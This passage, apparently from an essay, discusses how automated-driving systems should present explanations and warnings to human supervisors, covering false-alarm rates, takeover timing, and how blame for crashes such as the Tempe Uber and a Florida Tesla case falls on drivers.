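A plain statement hides uncertainty. CW-Net's concept readings were wrong so often that turning every high reading into a sentence would present many errors as fact. A reasonable compromise is to give the driver a few well-tested statements while the car is moving and keep the percentages for an engineer or a review after the run.

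#### Staying silent

A constant display draws attention away from the road. Kim and colleagues' on-road study, as Atakishiyev and colleagues summarise it, supported showing explanations only in risky situations when passengers would otherwise have too much to take in. But if the planner triggers the display, the screen will stay blank when the planner misses a hazard, and a driver may take the blank screen as reassurance. A separate check, using perception or the backup brake, should therefore trigger the display.

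A warning system needs to stay silent when nothing is wrong, because failures are rare and false alerts can easily outnumber real ones. Guy Mangiamele, whose firm tests new car technology, told reporters that a system like Tesla's might go 500 or 1,000 miles before getting something wrong, according to Carscoops. Suppose the car fails once in 500 miles, and the warning system catches every failure but also gives one false alert every 10 miles. The driver will get 50 false alerts for each real one, so only about 2% of alerts will be correct. For half of the alerts to be correct, the warning system could give only one false alert in 500 miles.

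Current monitors are far from that. Xiong and colleagues reported a rate of one false alarm a minute for theirs, which would mean 60 in an hour's drive. A driver who has dismissed 60 alarms is unlikely to respond quickly to the next.

Warning people earlier gives them more time, but the danger may not be visible yet, and Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers can mistake an early request for a false alarm. They propose predicting how long the particular driver will need in each situation and giving that much notice plus a margin. This would help with planned handovers, such as at a motorway exit, but it can't give the driver more time in a case like the phantom stopped vehicle, where the car brakes almost as soon as the planner makes its mistake.

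### Who gets the blame

A display could make supervisors easier to blame without helping them act. After a crash, a company could point out that the driver carried on even though the screen showed a low cyclist reading. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact.

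The aftermath of the Tempe crash gives the objection some support. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The operator was at fault for watching a screen instead of the road, but the safety board also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and too little protection against complacency.

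In August 2025, a Florida jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility for a fatal crash and assigned two-thirds to the driver, who had been using the company's Autopilot system. A manufacturer can therefore share legal liability for a Level 2 collision, although Carscoops writes that liability rests solely on the driver.

One reply is that explanations also give people power they would otherwise lack. Motional's safety driver could not repair the planner but did approach cyclists more slowly. It is fair to expect a trained employee to act on such a warning if the employer has explained what the readings mean and lets them stop the test. It is much less fair to expect this of an owner who bought the car to make driving easier, and unreasonable to expect it of a passenger.

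Another reply is that records can protect the supervisor. If the car logs when each message appeared, an investigator can calculate whether the person had time to use it. Suppose a message appeared four seconds before a car travelling at 15 metres per second hit an obstacle. Braking had to begin at least 16 metres before the obstacle, or about 1.1 seconds before impact at that speed, which left the supervisor 2.9 seconds to read the message, decide and react. In the invented distribution above, more than a third of drivers would need longer than that just to take over. The log has to be accurate, because a timestamp error of one second, which EU law permits, could change the investigator's conclusion.

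These replies work only if companies accept the calculation in advance. A company that wants to count an explanation as a warning should have to test its own display with ordinary drivers and show that nearly all of them can act on the explanation in time. If they can't, the explanation may still be worth showing because drivers can learn from it, but the car has to handle the emergency itself.
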